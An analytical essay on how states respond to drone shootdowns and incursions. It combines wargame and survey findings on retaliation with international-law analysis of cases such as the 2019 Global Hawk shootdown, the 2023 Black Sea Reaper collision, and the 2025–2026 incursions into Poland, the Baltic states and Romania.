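- **Location.** The drone fell on Turkish soil. Turkey said it had warned the jet ten times in five minutes, but Moscow insisted that the jet had never left Syrian airspace, according to SBS's *Turkey shoots down Russian warplane*. From Moscow's point of view, only the second shootdown was an attack on an aircraft that had every right to be there.
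- **Value and timing.** A bomber is worth far more than an Orlan-10, and this was the second shootdown in six weeks. Russia might have reacted less strongly to an isolated incident.

The first difference partly supports Lin-Greenberg, since he argues that drones are easier to disown. The other two could have led to a harsher response to the bomber's loss even if nobody had died. The comparison therefore fits his argument, but it doesn't show how much of the difference in response was due to the crew. Russia did not attack Turkish territory even after losing the bomber and one of its crew.

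Other incidents also suggest that states respond less forcefully to losing a drone than to attacks on their personnel. In May 2017, Iranian officials threatened strikes on Pakistani territory after militants based there attacked Iranian security forces. When Pakistan shot down an Iranian drone the next month, Iran made no public comment. In 1969, the United States mobilised a large force after North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane and killed 31 Americans. These cases are informative but not a fair sample, because governments tend to send drones where they expect to lose aircraft, and some losses never become public.

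### Fewer reprisals, but more shootdowns

Armed forces will probably shoot down drones more often if doing so carries little risk. In Lin-Greenberg's dissertation, 78 officers considered an armed aircraft that was approaching a coalition base and not answering the radio. Fifty-one per cent would shoot it down if it were a drone, compared with 10 per cent if it were a crewed jet. Among 303 members of the public, the figures were 36 and 9 per cent.

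In a second scenario, the seven teams from the wargame faced a similar intruder. The three that faced a crewed jet looked for innocent explanations, such as a defecting pilot or a broken radio, and planned to escort it away. The teams that faced a drone were quicker to assume an attack, and some skipped the steps that would have given it a chance to leave. One officer pointed out that warning shots are useless if nobody is on board to see them. But a drone can also stray off course, for instance because someone has spoofed its navigation.

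In an earlier wargame, which CNAS held over two days in October 2015 and reported in *Game of Drones*, the teams playing states also did not hesitate to shoot down drones in their territory and risked little backlash by doing so. CNAS also warns that a government might send a drone in the hope that its rival would destroy it and look like the aggressor.

The overall risk depends on how often shootdowns happen and how likely each one is to lead to retaliation. Suppose two hostile countries fly crewed patrols along a disputed border. One patrol aircraft is shot down each year, with a 30 per cent chance of retaliation. When the countries switch to drones, the chance of retaliation falls to 10 per cent per shootdown, but shootdowns rise to five a year. The expected number of retaliations therefore rises from 0.3 to 0.5 a year.

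| Patrols | Shootdowns a year | Chance of retaliation after each | Expected retaliations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft only | 1 | 30% | 0.3 |
| Drones only | 5 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 crewed, 5 drones | 30% for crewed, 10% for drones | 0.8 |

Each shootdown is only a third as likely to lead to retaliation when the aircraft is a drone, but with five drone shootdowns a year, the countries should expect more retaliation overall. With three, they should expect the same amount as without drones. If the five incidents are independent, the chance of at least one retaliation in a year rises from 30 to 41 per cent. It would rise further if each new loss made the owner angrier. One of Lin-Greenberg's drone teams threatened to use force after the next attack.

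The numbers in the example are invented, but the officers' answers suggest that they are not absurd. Multiplying the share of officers who would shoot down an intruder by the share who would answer a shootdown with an airstrike gives about 11 per cent for drones and 6 per cent for crewed aircraft whose pilot dies. These figures are only illustrative, because the two questions described different aircraft in different places. They also leave out any increase in the number of flights.

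The last row of the table matters because armies have often added drones to their crewed aircraft instead of replacing them. CSIS found that the US military's surveillance aircraft flew about nine times as many hours in 2016 as in 2002, while the hours flown by crewed ones stayed roughly constant. Much of the growth came from hunting militants who could rarely shoot back, so the risk of a clash between states did not necessarily grow ninefold. But Lin-Greenberg's finding is about drones flown in place of crewed aircraft, and a drone on a mission that nobody would otherwise have flown creates a new chance of an incident.

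Drone flights near disputed territory have also become more common. Japanese fighters intercepted 30 Chinese drones in the year to March 2025, up from nine the year before, according to Japanese military figures reported by SpaceWar. Taiwan's experience suggests that restraint can encourage such flights. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, argues that Chinese drones returned in greater numbers after Taiwan responded to the first ones in 2022 with warning flares. China had other reasons to increase the pressure on Taiwan that summer. Taiwan was also deciding whether to shoot down drones, not whether to retaliate for the loss of one. But a government that never responds to the loss of its drones could similarly invite more shootdowns.

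Retaliation for the loss of a drone may be milder, so more retaliations would not necessarily mean more harm. After Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, for instance, the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike. If each retaliation for a drone did half as much damage as one for a crewed aircraft, the five drone shootdowns in the example would cause slightly less total harm than the single crewed one. Lin-Greenberg similarly expects more confrontations but few that grow into wider conflicts. He also warns of a "moral hazard" in which leaders who think drones are safe to use may get into more confrontations.

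### What the experiments leave out

Lin-Greenberg's games stopped after one move. Katunia's actions were scripted, so it could not respond to the airstrikes or shoot down another drone. The games therefore measured whether a first reprisal was likely, but not whether the two sides would keep retaliating and escalate the crisis. The players also represented a superpower facing a much weaker country. A smaller state that had lost its only good surveillance drone might have reacted more strongly.

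The type of drone probably affected the results too. The players regarded the Predator as old and "mostly disposable", and some said they would take greater risks over an aircraft with secret equipment. This makes the finding more plausible for the small drones that armies now buy by the thousand. A government that would not go to war over a $4 million Predator is unlikely to do so over a $2,000 quadcopter. It might still retaliate if the quadcopter was guarding a patrol and soldiers died because it was gone.

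### Drones that carry explosives

In Lin-Greenberg's main scenario, the enemy shot down an unarmed aircraft flying over friendly territory. A government that launches a one-way explosive drone at a barracks, by contrast, has already accepted losing it and would find it hard to present the interception as an outrage. Retaliation for the loss itself is therefore even less likely than for the loss of a surveillance drone, although no experiment has tested this directly.

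The greater danger is that the country under attack will retaliate. Shooting the drone down reduces this danger by preventing deaths that would make people demand revenge. If the defenders let the drone through to avoid a confrontation, and it killed 20 soldiers, they would probably face a much worse crisis. Shooting down an explosive drone on its way to a target will usually be less escalatory than letting it through.

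Shooting down a drone may not end the crisis, because people also react to what the attacker tried to do. The surveys suggest this, since Americans wanted a stronger response to an attack on a crewed aircraft even after the pilot was rescued. By the same reasoning, soldiers who have just shot down a drone sent to bomb their barracks may still want a response.

A clash between Israel and Iran shows how shooting down a drone can lead to escalation. On 10 February 2018, Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria. Israel claimed the drone was armed and on its way to attack. Israeli jets then struck Iranian targets in Syria, including the air base that had launched the drone. Syrian missiles brought down one of the jets, an F-16, whose two crew members ejected and reached safety. Israel responded by attacking 12 Syrian and Iranian targets, mostly near Damascus.

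CSIS treats the clash as evidence that an incident involving a drone can quickly grow into fighting that involves crewed aircraft and bases. This is right, and it is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's argument. Israel started the escalation, rather than Iran, which had lost the drone. Israel considered destroying the drone too small a punishment to deter another flight. The largest wave of strikes came only after Israel had lost a crewed jet, as Lin-Greenberg's argument would predict.

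The argument for expecting restraint from the other side applies only when the defenders destroy nothing but a machine. If they also fire at the drone's pilot, they may kill a soldier and give the other side a stronger reason to retaliate.

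## How does attacking a drone differ in peacetime and in wartime?

In war, soldiers may destroy an enemy's military drone wherever the law allows them to fight, and may usually attack its crew and launch site. In peacetime, a state may generally shoot down a foreign military drone that enters its airspace without permission, but over the open sea it may do so only if the drone is attacking or about to attack. Lawyers disagree about civilian drones, and about whether shooting down a single drone can start an armed conflict between two countries.

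### What soldiers may attack in war

Additional Protocol I defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. An object can contribute by its "nature, location, purpose or use", as quoted in Boothby's article for the Lieber Institute. A military drone contributes by its nature, so soldiers may destroy it even while it is in its packing crate.

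Warring states may attack each other's drones over either side's territory and over the open sea, but not normally over a neutral country. The 1907 Hague Convention V makes neutral territory inviolable, so a jet chasing an enemy drone should turn back at a neutral border and leave the drone to that country's forces.

An ordinary building, such as a barn, becomes a military objective when a crew flies drones from it and a civilian object again when the crew leaves for good. If the enemy has good reason to expect the crew to return, the barn remains a lawful target because of its intended purpose. A crew on the roof of a block of flats is also a lawful target, but the attackers must weigh the danger to the residents and, if they can, wait until the crew drives away.

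The same reasoning applies to a drone base's power supply. According to Boothby, a substation that supplies a military airfield can be a lawful target. But if the airfield has back-up generators, cutting the power may achieve little, while civilians may lose their heating when it is ten degrees below zero.

In peacetime, firing at a drone's crew needs its own justification, even if destroying the drone is plainly lawful.

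### Whose airspace is it, and whose drone?

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on international civil aviation, has 193 parties. It recognises that each state has complete sovereignty over the airspace above its land and territorial waters, which extend up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) from the coast. Beyond that, foreign military aircraft may fly without the coastal state's permission.

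Article 3 of the Chicago Convention divides aircraft into civil and state aircraft, and most of the treaty applies only to civil ones. Aircraft "used in military, customs and police services" count as state aircraft, so the classification depends on use rather than design. The same model of quadcopter is a state aircraft when a soldier flies it on patrol and a civil aircraft when a tourist flies it over a beach.

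Article 3 also forbids state aircraft from flying over another state's territory without that state's permission. Article 8 requires special authorisation for any aircraft flown without a pilot over another party's territory.

The convention does not say that a state may shoot down a military drone that breaks these rules, but Deeks and Anderson (2019), in *Iran Shoots Down a U.S. Drone*, infer such a right from what states have done. In 2013, Japan concluded that the cameras on Chinese drones could detect its signals, and approved a policy of shooting down foreign drones that ignored warnings to leave. Israel shot down a drone arriving from Syria in 2017, and India shot down what was reportedly a Pakistani one in 2019.

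Some of their evidence is weak. One Israeli example took place during the 2014 war in Gaza, and in another, Israel hit the drone before it entered Israeli airspace. A case from 2026 fits better. According to Just Security, an American website on security law, a French jet shot down a drone over Latvia that the Latvian army believed had strayed there because of Russian electronic warfare.

Deeks and Anderson think states expect one another to warn a crewed military aircraft before firing at it in peacetime, because it may be lost or in distress. They are less sure whether a state must, or even can, warn a drone.

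The legal basis for shooting down an intruding drone is also disputed, which affects what a government may do next. A government that claims self-defence implies that it is under armed attack and might also be entitled to strike the base that launched the drone. In Just Security's *Iran’s Shifting Views on Self-Defense and ‘Intraterritorial’ Force*, the lawyers Ingber and Haque argue that a government doesn't need to make this claim. In Ingber's view, destroying a surveillance drone over one's own land is not force against another state's territory or independence. Haque suggests that destroying the drone may be a domestic matter, outside the "international relations" that the UN Charter regulates. Both arguments are safer than self-defence because a state could use either to justify destroying the drone without claiming a right to do more.

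### Does the ban on shooting at civil aircraft cover drones?

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Eight months later, the parties to the Chicago Convention adopted Article 3 bis, which requires every state to "refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight". If a state intercepts a civil aircraft, it must not endanger the people on board or the aircraft's safety. The article does not change states' rights under the UN Charter, including the right of self-defence. It had 156 parties by February 2024, and many lawyers think the rule binds other states too.

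Kurtpınar and Scott (2024), in *The legality of countering potential threats posed by drones*, argue that Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention protects civilian drones. Its ban on weapons does not mention people on board, and the UN's aviation agency treats the article as applying to remotely piloted aircraft. On their reading, a state may not use missiles, lasers or high-power microwaves against a civilian drone unless it is defending itself against an armed attack by another state. Delivering drugs to a prison or disrupting an airport would not count as such an attack. Taking over the drone's controls and landing it safely might still be lawful, because it is closer to an interception than an attack.

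That would make many police counter-drone measures unlawful, sometimes with absurd results. Kurtpınar and Scott mention a man sentenced to three years in prison for planning to attack a 2022 football match in Barcelona with an explosive drone. Suppose he had launched it and the police could not take over its controls. Because no state was attacking Spain, under their reading the police could not lawfully have destroyed the drone on its way to a stadium that holds about 100,000 people.

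They acknowledge that the article's drafters had crewed aircraft in mind. Many countries have since passed laws that let police bring down dangerous drones, which suggests that governments don't regard the article as a ban on doing so. The better reading is that it protects aircraft for the sake of the people in them, so it doesn't cover a small drone that cannot carry anyone. On that reading, an air taxi with passengers but no pilot would have full protection.

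### The Global Hawk, June 2019

Shortly after four in the morning on 20 June 2019, an Iranian missile destroyed an American RQ-4A Global Hawk near the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. The drone was an unarmed naval surveillance aircraft with about the wingspan of a Boeing 737. It cost about $123 million, more than an F-35 fighter, according to C4ISRNET, a defence technology website. Relations were already bad. The United States had left the 2015 nuclear deal the year before, and it blamed Iran for attacks on two oil tankers a week earlier.

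Whether Iran had a right to fire depended on where the drone was. U.S. Central Command (2019) called the shootdown "an unprovoked attack" in international airspace. U.S. Air Forces Central Command (2019) put the drone about 34 km from the nearest point on the Iranian coast, outside the 22 km limit. Iran's foreign minister published coordinates about 15 km from the coast, inside that limit. The two positions are about 17 km apart.

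Neither side proved its account. Iran displayed wreckage that it said came from its own waters, but debris from a high-flying aircraft can land far from where the missile hit. Russia supported Iran's version. Some American officials reportedly doubted that the drone had stayed outside Iranian airspace throughout its flight.

Iran told the UN it had given "repeated radio warnings", but Deeks and Anderson, writing on the day, found no mention of them in press reports. An Iranian general said an American P-8 patrol plane with 35 people on board had entered Iranian airspace and that Iran had chosen not to shoot it down. President Trump later said Iran had been "very wise" to spare it.

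If the Global Hawk drone was in Iranian airspace, most lawyers would accept that Iran could shoot it down, at least after a warning. Iran nevertheless claimed self-defence, without describing the flight as an armed attack. Ingber and Haque point out that Iran had told the International Court of Justice years earlier that a state doesn't need to invoke self-defence to keep aircraft out of its airspace. Opinio Juris' *The Global Hawk Incident* (2019) argues that the law on resorting to force governs the shootdown wherever the drone was, though its location still affects whether Iran acted lawfully.

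#### The strike that Trump called off

The United States prepared to attack Iranian radar and missile sites that evening. Trump later tweeted that he had stopped the operation ten minutes before it was due to begin, after learning that about 150 people might die. He wrote that this was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". In a leaked cable, Britain's ambassador wrote that this explanation "doesn't stand up", and one report gave much of the credit for stopping the attack to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Joseph Dunford, who had urged caution.

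Michael Schmitt writes in Just Security that proportionality in self-defence depends on the force a state needs to stop an attack and restore its security, not on how the deaths compare with the loss of a drone. That force may be more or less than the attacker used. The separate proportionality rule in the law of armed conflict counts only civilian harm, not the deaths of enemy soldiers.

Schmitt thinks the strikes would probably have been unlawful even if the drone had been in international airspace and its loss had counted as an armed attack. The attack was over, and the public evidence did not suggest that Iran was planning more. Force used only to punish is retaliation, which the Charter does not allow. Trump's decision not to strike was therefore probably legally correct, although the reason he gave for it was legally weak.

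#### The cyberattack

The United States attacked Iranian military computers instead. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. struck Iranian military computers after downing of drone* (2019) said that Trump approved the operation and that it disabled systems controlling rocket and missile launchers. The military had developed the plan over several weeks and had offered it as an option after the tanker attacks, so it was not purely a response to the drone's loss. Iranian officials said the attack had failed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Attack on Iranian computer systems* (2019), and the public evidence does not show which account is correct.

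The United States then sanctioned Iran's supreme leader on 24 June and kept flying drones in the region. The incident is consistent with the experiments on retaliation. This drone cost more than most fighter jets, so its price alone cannot explain the restraint, and the fact that nobody had died probably mattered more.

### The Black Sea, March 2023

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea. According to the United States, the jets dumped fuel on the drone several times before one of them hit its propeller. The drone's operators then had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had lost control after a sharp manoeuvre.

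Video from the drone supports most of the American account. It shows a jet releasing fuel as it passes, then a break in the picture, and then a damaged propeller. It doesn't show the collision, and American officials were not sure the pilot meant to hit the drone.

Russia also complained that the Reaper had entered an area Russia had declared closed for its war in Ukraine. But a state cannot gain sovereignty over international airspace by declaring it closed. Under peacetime rules, Russia had no right to damage the drone, whether or not its pilots intended to hit it. The United States protested and soon resumed its flights, without using force.

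CERL's *Russia’s disruption of U.S. drone was within the laws of armed conflict*, from an ethics and law centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues instead that the interception was lawful. The law of armed conflict could justify it only if that law applied between Russia and the United States and the drone was a military objective. If the Reaper was sending Ukraine the positions of Russian ships, Russia could argue that the drone was contributing to Ukraine's attacks. That argument is much weaker if the drone was only gathering intelligence for Washington. The public does not know which it was doing.

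A military can have a better reason to shoot down a drone in international airspace if it is approaching a warship. In February 2026, an American F-35C shot down an Iranian Shahed-139 that was heading for the aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln*, about 800 km from Iran. An American official said the drone had approached "aggressively" but with "unclear intent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iranian drone flying ‘aggressively’ shot down by US F-35 in Arabian Sea* (2026). Talks between the two governments remained scheduled, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The two countries went to war later that month, but they had far larger disputes than the shootdown, including over Iran's nuclear programme.

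### Can one downed drone start an armed conflict?

The law of armed conflict can apply without a declaration of war. Once it applies, soldiers on each side become lawful targets under that law, and those captured may become prisoners of war.

The usual test, set by the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, is that an international armed conflict exists whenever states resort to armed force against each other. Taken literally, this means one shot is enough. The length and intensity of the fighting don't matter under the Pentagon's law of war manual either. Schmitt took this view in 2019, writing that Iran had started an international armed conflict with the United States by shooting down the Global Hawk.

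Others hold that a single shot is not enough to create an armed conflict. A committee of the International Law Association, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, concluded in 2010 that an armed conflict requires fighting of some intensity. The 2019 shootdown and the 2023 collision would both fall well short of that standard.

Intention may also matter. On 7 May 2026, three Ukrainian drones entered Latvia from Russia, and one exploded at an oil storage site. Ukraine said that Russia had deliberately diverted them from targets in Russia. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures*, by Schmitt and Klonowska, argues that if Russia did this to cause harm in Latvia, it started an armed conflict with Latvia. If the drones strayed because Russia was trying to protect its own oil sites, they argue, it did not, because "resort" to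 force implies a purpose. They also think that entering another state's airspace without causing tangible harm does not start an armed conflict, even if deliberate.

Under this approach, if the Russian pilot over the Black Sea hit the Reaper by accident, the collision would probably not have started an armed conflict. Iran's missile launch would have started one because it was deliberate.

A low threshold for armed conflict makes sense when people are involved, because a captured pilot needs protection from the first day. That reason largely disappears when only a machine is lost, while a finding of armed conflict would make thousands of soldiers lawful targets. The United States and Iran did not treat each other's troops as enemy targets after Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019.

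The most convincing position is that whether an attack on a drone starts an armed conflict also depends on where it happens. A state that removes an intruding drone from its own airspace is enforcing its border, and it would be odd if this started an armed conflict. Ingber and Haque's arguments lend some support to this view, although they are about the Charter. A state that deliberately destroys another's military drone in international airspace probably does start an armed conflict under the usual test. If neither side fires again, though, the conflict will end almost at once and have few practical effects.

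### In war, the target matters more than the drone

Once two countries are at war, losing another drone rarely escalates the conflict. Russia and Ukraine destroy each other's drones every day without treating each loss as a new provocation. The greater danger of escalation comes from the targets drones can reach. CSIS makes a similar point about the 2018 clash between Israel and Iran, which widened when Israel attacked the base of an Iranian drone it had shot down.

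#### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 drones that its security service had smuggled into the country in lorries. One of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials estimated that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10.

The bombers were lawful targets because Russia used such aircraft to fire cruise missiles at Ukraine. The use of civilian lorries is harder to judge, because the law forbids perfidy, which includes killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to be a civilian. The attack probably falls outside that ban because it was aimed at parked aircraft, but it would be harder to defend if the plan had been to kill their crews.

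The same bombers can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia's published nuclear policy allows it to use such weapons if an attack would disrupt its nuclear forces' ability to respond. Russia did not use nuclear weapons. A few days after the attack, it launched more than 400 drones and some 40 missiles at Ukraine and called this retaliation. But it had sent 472 drones the night before its bombers were attacked, so it is hard to tell how much of the later raid was a response.

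Russia's restraint does not prove that such attacks are safe. The drones damaged one part of its nuclear forces but left its submarines and land-based missiles untouched, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to follow up with. The same attack by a nuclear-armed state could have looked like the start of an attempt to disarm Russia. An attack on the radars that warn of incoming missiles could be more dangerous, because it could leave a government unsure whether a nuclear attack was under way. Ukrainian drones hit one such site in May 2024, which worried American officials.

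#### India and Pakistan

In May 2025, India and Pakistan became the first two nuclear-armed states to use drones against each other on a large scale. In April, gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India struck what it called militant camps in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft, though the number is disputed.

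Much of the fighting then shifted to drones. On 8 May, India used Israeli-made one-way attack drones against Pakistani air defences, including at Lahore. It described this as a response to Pakistani drones and missiles aimed at its military sites. India also said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones at 36 places that night. Pakistan denied this and claimed to have shot down 77 Indian drones by the next day. Both governments had reason to exaggerate their successes.

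On 10 May, India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, including one in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan attacked Indian bases, and the two sides agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon.

The drones may have calmed the conflict at first, because they let both governments hit back without risking more pilots. But they also helped move the fighting from alleged militant camps to air defences. An army that loses its radars cannot easily tell what is coming next or protect its most important bases, so it has more reason to strike while it still can. Each government justified its next attack by citing what the other had struck or tried to strike, not its own drone losses.

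### Place and setting compared

The table covers attacks on a foreign military drone. Peacetime law applies in a crisis until fighting begins, because "crisis" is not a legal category. However, commanders in a crisis have less time to decide and are more likely to expect an attack.

| Where the drone is | Setting | Legal basis for destroying it | Main escalation risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own airspace | Peace | Control of national airspace, with a warning if feasible | Firing on a crewed aircraft by mistake |
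| Own airspace | Crisis | The same, or self-defence if the drone is part of an armed attack | Going on to strike the drone's base |
| Own airspace | War | Law of armed conflict | Little from the drone's loss; more from hitting an airliner |
| International airspace | Peace | None, unless the drone is attacking or about to attack | The owner retaliates for what it sees as an unlawful attack |
| International airspace | Crisis | The same as in peace | Mistaking surveillance for an attack, or disputing where the drone was |
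| International airspace | War | Law of armed conflict, if the drone belongs to the enemy | Hitting a neutral country's drone |
| The other state's airspace | Peace | None without that state's consent, except in self-defence | The other state sees the attack as an invasion of its airspace |
| The other state's airspace | Crisis | Self-defence only, if necessary and proportionate | Killing people at the base and starting a war |
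| The other state's airspace | War | Law of armed conflict, which also covers parked drones, crews and launch sites | Hitting nuclear forces, warning radars or command posts |

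## When does a drone crossing a border justify force against the state responsible?

A drone that crosses a border justifies force against the state responsible only if the crossing is an armed attack, or is about to become one, and nothing less will stop it. Shooting down the drone itself is much easier to justify. Russian and Ukrainian drones have entered NATO countries dozens of times since 2022, and the allies have shot down some of them. No ally has attacked the forces that launched them, and on the public evidence none had the right to do so.

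### From trespass to armed attack

A state that flies a military drone into another country's airspace without permission violates that country's sovereignty, even if the drone strayed off course. The state can plead force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control. In 1946, for example, the United States promised Yugoslavia that American planes would not enter its airspace unless forced to by something like bad weather or mechanical trouble. Michael Schmitt notes in *Legally Available Options in Response to Russia's Penetrations of NATO Airspace* (Just Security, 2025) that the plea fails if the state's own neglect caused the problem. A state that launches hundreds of drones a night beside a border would also struggle to argue that it could not foresee one straying across.

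A use of force is more serious than a violation of sovereignty. Wrecking a building with a drone usually qualifies, but lawyers dispute whether the law also requires a particular purpose. If it does, the damage alone is not enough. Flying a camera drone across a border is usually not a use of force. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice treated American reconnaissance flights as violations of sovereignty, not as force.

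Armed drones that cross a border without exploding are harder to classify. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Testing NATO's Resolve* (2025), the lawyer Vanessa Vohs argues that their presence is at least a threat of force, which the UN Charter also forbids. Schmitt and Klonowska, writing for Just Security, lean towards calling it a use of force. However, a 2019 study cited in Fordoński's *Armed attack under Article 5* (2026) found that states generally treated drone intrusions only as violations of sovereignty.

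Only an armed attack gives a state the right to use force in self-defence. In the Nicaragua case, the United States argued that it was defending El Salvador against Nicaragua, which had allegedly armed Salvadoran rebels. The International Court of Justice held that supplying weapons to rebels was not an armed attack. It reserved that term for "the most grave forms of the use of force" and distinguished it from a "mere frontier incident".

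The Oil Platforms judgment of 2003 concerned American attacks on Iranian oil installations in 1987 and 1988. The United States had acted after a missile hit a tanker flying its flag and a mine damaged one of its warships. The Court did not rule out that mining a single warship could be an armed attack. But it found the evidence of Iran's responsibility inconclusive and rejected the American claim of self-defence.

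The United States rejects the Court's threshold and treats every unlawful use of force as an armed attack. This makes less practical difference than it seems, because the United States accepts that self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. If one stray drone has crashed and no more are coming, force is not necessary because there is no attack left to stop.

### Acting before the explosion

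Many governments accept that a state may defend itself against an attack that has not begun if the attack is imminent, but the International Court of Justice has never decided the question. In 1837 British forces destroyed an American ship, the *Caroline*, that was helping rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that self-defence required a threat that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". In the European Policy Centre's *Shooting Down an Enemy Aircraft is Far from Simple Under International Law* (2025), Juraj Majcin applies this test to incursions and writes that the Court has repeatedly referred to it.

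Necessity requires a state to try any peaceful means that would work before using force. On 19 September 2025, three armed Russian MiG-31 fighters flew through Estonian airspace for about 12 minutes. Allied jets escorted them out, and Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, said commanders had seen no immediate threat. Majcin thinks such a flight is not an armed attack in itself. Schmitt thinks Estonia could reasonably have treated it as one, because armed jets that ignore an order to leave may be about to fire.

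Destroying an incoming drone is nearly always proportionate, because a state can rarely stop the attack with less force. Bombing the launch site requires a further reason, such as evidence that the crew there is preparing to launch more drones.

### Poland, September 2025

During a Russian raid on Ukraine on the night of 9–10 September 2025, drones flew into Poland over about seven hours, mostly from Belarus. Poland reported 19 incursions to the UN Security Council. *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025) cites Polish prime minister Donald Tusk's figure of 21 drones. Some later counts go up to 30.

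Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s shot down three or four of the drones. NATO (2025) also credited Italian radar aircraft, a tanker and German Patriot batteries. Other drones crashed across Poland, some after flying several hundred kilometres. Nobody was hurt, but a house near Lublin was damaged. Liang thinks debris from a NATO interceptor probably caused the damage. *Testing the Threshold* (van den Berg and Stijnman, 2025) says a missile from a Polish F-16 may have misfired and hit the house.

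The Polish and German governments first said that the drones were armed. On that basis, Allen Weiner told Stanford Law School (2025) that sending them was an act of aggression. But investigators later found no armed drones among them, according to Deep Cuts. Most appear to have been Gerberas, cheap foam-and-plywood aircraft that Russia often uses as decoys. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, called them "all duds" and concluded that Russia was testing NATO without wanting to start a war.

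Russia denied aiming at Poland, while Belarus's chief of staff blamed jamming by both sides in the war. Van den Berg and Stijnman consider an accident unlikely because so many drones crossed and many carried extra fuel tanks in place of explosives. The tanks suggest intent but don't prove it, since a decoy meant to circle over western Ukraine could also use the extra range.

Vohs concludes that the drone incursion into Poland was an illegal use of force but not an armed attack. Majcin disagrees, because Poland could not know whether a drone was armed until it hit something. Schmitt also thinks Poland could reasonably have treated it as an armed attack. He argues that after months of threats, Russia should bear the risk that others misread its intentions.

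Fordoński goes further than Majcin or Schmitt. In his view, some of the drones were attacking the logistics hub at Rzeszów-Jasionka, through which most aid for Ukraine passes. The rest, he says, flew deep into Poland to undermine NATO's promise of collective defence, which he calls an "intangible" target. He concludes that Poland and three allies exercised collective self-defence under Article 5 of NATO's treaty without invoking it. As evidence, he cites Poland's statement to the Security Council that it had shot the drones down "pre-emptively".

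If the drones really were heading for Rzeszów, destroying them was plausibly self-defence. The argument that they were attacking something intangible, such as confidence in an alliance, is much weaker. If undermining that confidence counted as an armed attack, a hostile speech might qualify.

These lawyers disagree partly because they are judging different moments. At two in the morning, Poland had to assume that aircraft resembling Russia's explosive drones might explode, and it was right to shoot. A week later, it had examined the wreckage and the incursion was over. Even on Schmitt's view, striking a launch site then would have been hard to justify, because it would no longer have stopped anything.

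### The Baltic states, spring 2026

In March 2026, Ukrainian drones attacking oil sites in Russia began to stray into the Baltic states. One crashed in Lithuania, another crashed in Latvia, and a third hit the chimney of an Estonian power station. On 7 May, three more entered Latvia from Russia. One exploded at an oil depot 40 km from the border, damaging empty tanks and starting a small fire. Another crashed in a field, and the third left Latvian airspace.

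Latvia protested to Russia, although the drones were Ukrainian. The incident also brought down Latvia's government. The defence minister resigned, the coalition collapsed, and the prime minister resigned.

Schmitt and Klonowska argue that Russia can be responsible for damage done by Ukrainian drones if its electronic warfare sent them off course. Russia could not excuse itself by citing the need to protect its refineries, because it created the danger by invading Ukraine. It also could not claim self-defence, because a state has no right of self-defence against another state's lawful self-defence.

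Whether Russia used force against Latvia depends largely on how it interfered with the drones. Spoofing can sometimes steer a drone to chosen coordinates, whereas nobody can reliably predict where a jammed drone will go. If Russia steered the drones into Latvia to cause damage, it used force against Latvia just as if it had launched them itself. If it was jamming everything near its oil terminals, the case for calling that a use of force is much weaker. Ukraine says its investigation proved that Russia diverted the drones deliberately, but Ukraine has an obvious interest in blaming someone else for where its drones landed.

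Even if the diversion was deliberate, Schmitt and Klonowska think the damage fell short of an armed attack by the Court's standard. On the American view, at least the explosion at the depot and the damage to the power station would qualify as armed attacks.

### Galați, May 2026

In the early hours of 29 May 2026, a Russian Geran-2 drone carrying about 50 kg of explosives hit the roof of a block of flats in Galați, a Romanian port on the Danube. It started a fire and injured a 14-year-old boy and a 53-year-old woman. Russia had sent 232 drones and a ballistic missile at Ukraine that night. Coca-Constantinescu's *Romania dispatch* reports that this was the first time a Russian drone had injured Romanian civilians in a densely populated area.

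Romanian radar tracked the drone into the city, but the defence ministry said there was "no opportunity" to intercept it. Oana Lungescu, a former NATO spokesperson, gave Braw a slightly different explanation in *Does a stray drone constitute an attack?* She said Romanian pilots had permission to fire, but it was too risky to bring the drone down over people's homes.

Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, held Russia fully responsible but suggested that Ukrainian air defences had probably hit the drone and changed its course. Vladimir Putin suggested that the drone might have been Ukrainian. Romania expelled the Russian consul in Constanța and closed the consulate, but its military told the public that the incident was not an attack on Romania.

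The drones over Poland were probably there on purpose but carried no explosives, while the one at Galați was fully armed but had probably gone astray. The Galați incident is easier to classify as a use of force because it caused physical harm, but it is hard to classify as an armed attack because it was apparently unintentional.

### Does force "against" a state need a purpose?

The Charter forbids force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". In Just Security's *Drones Over Europe*, van Benthem and Schmitt (2026) examine whether this prohibition covers unintended harm. They conclude that the law is unclear but see several signs that it requires some kind of intent.

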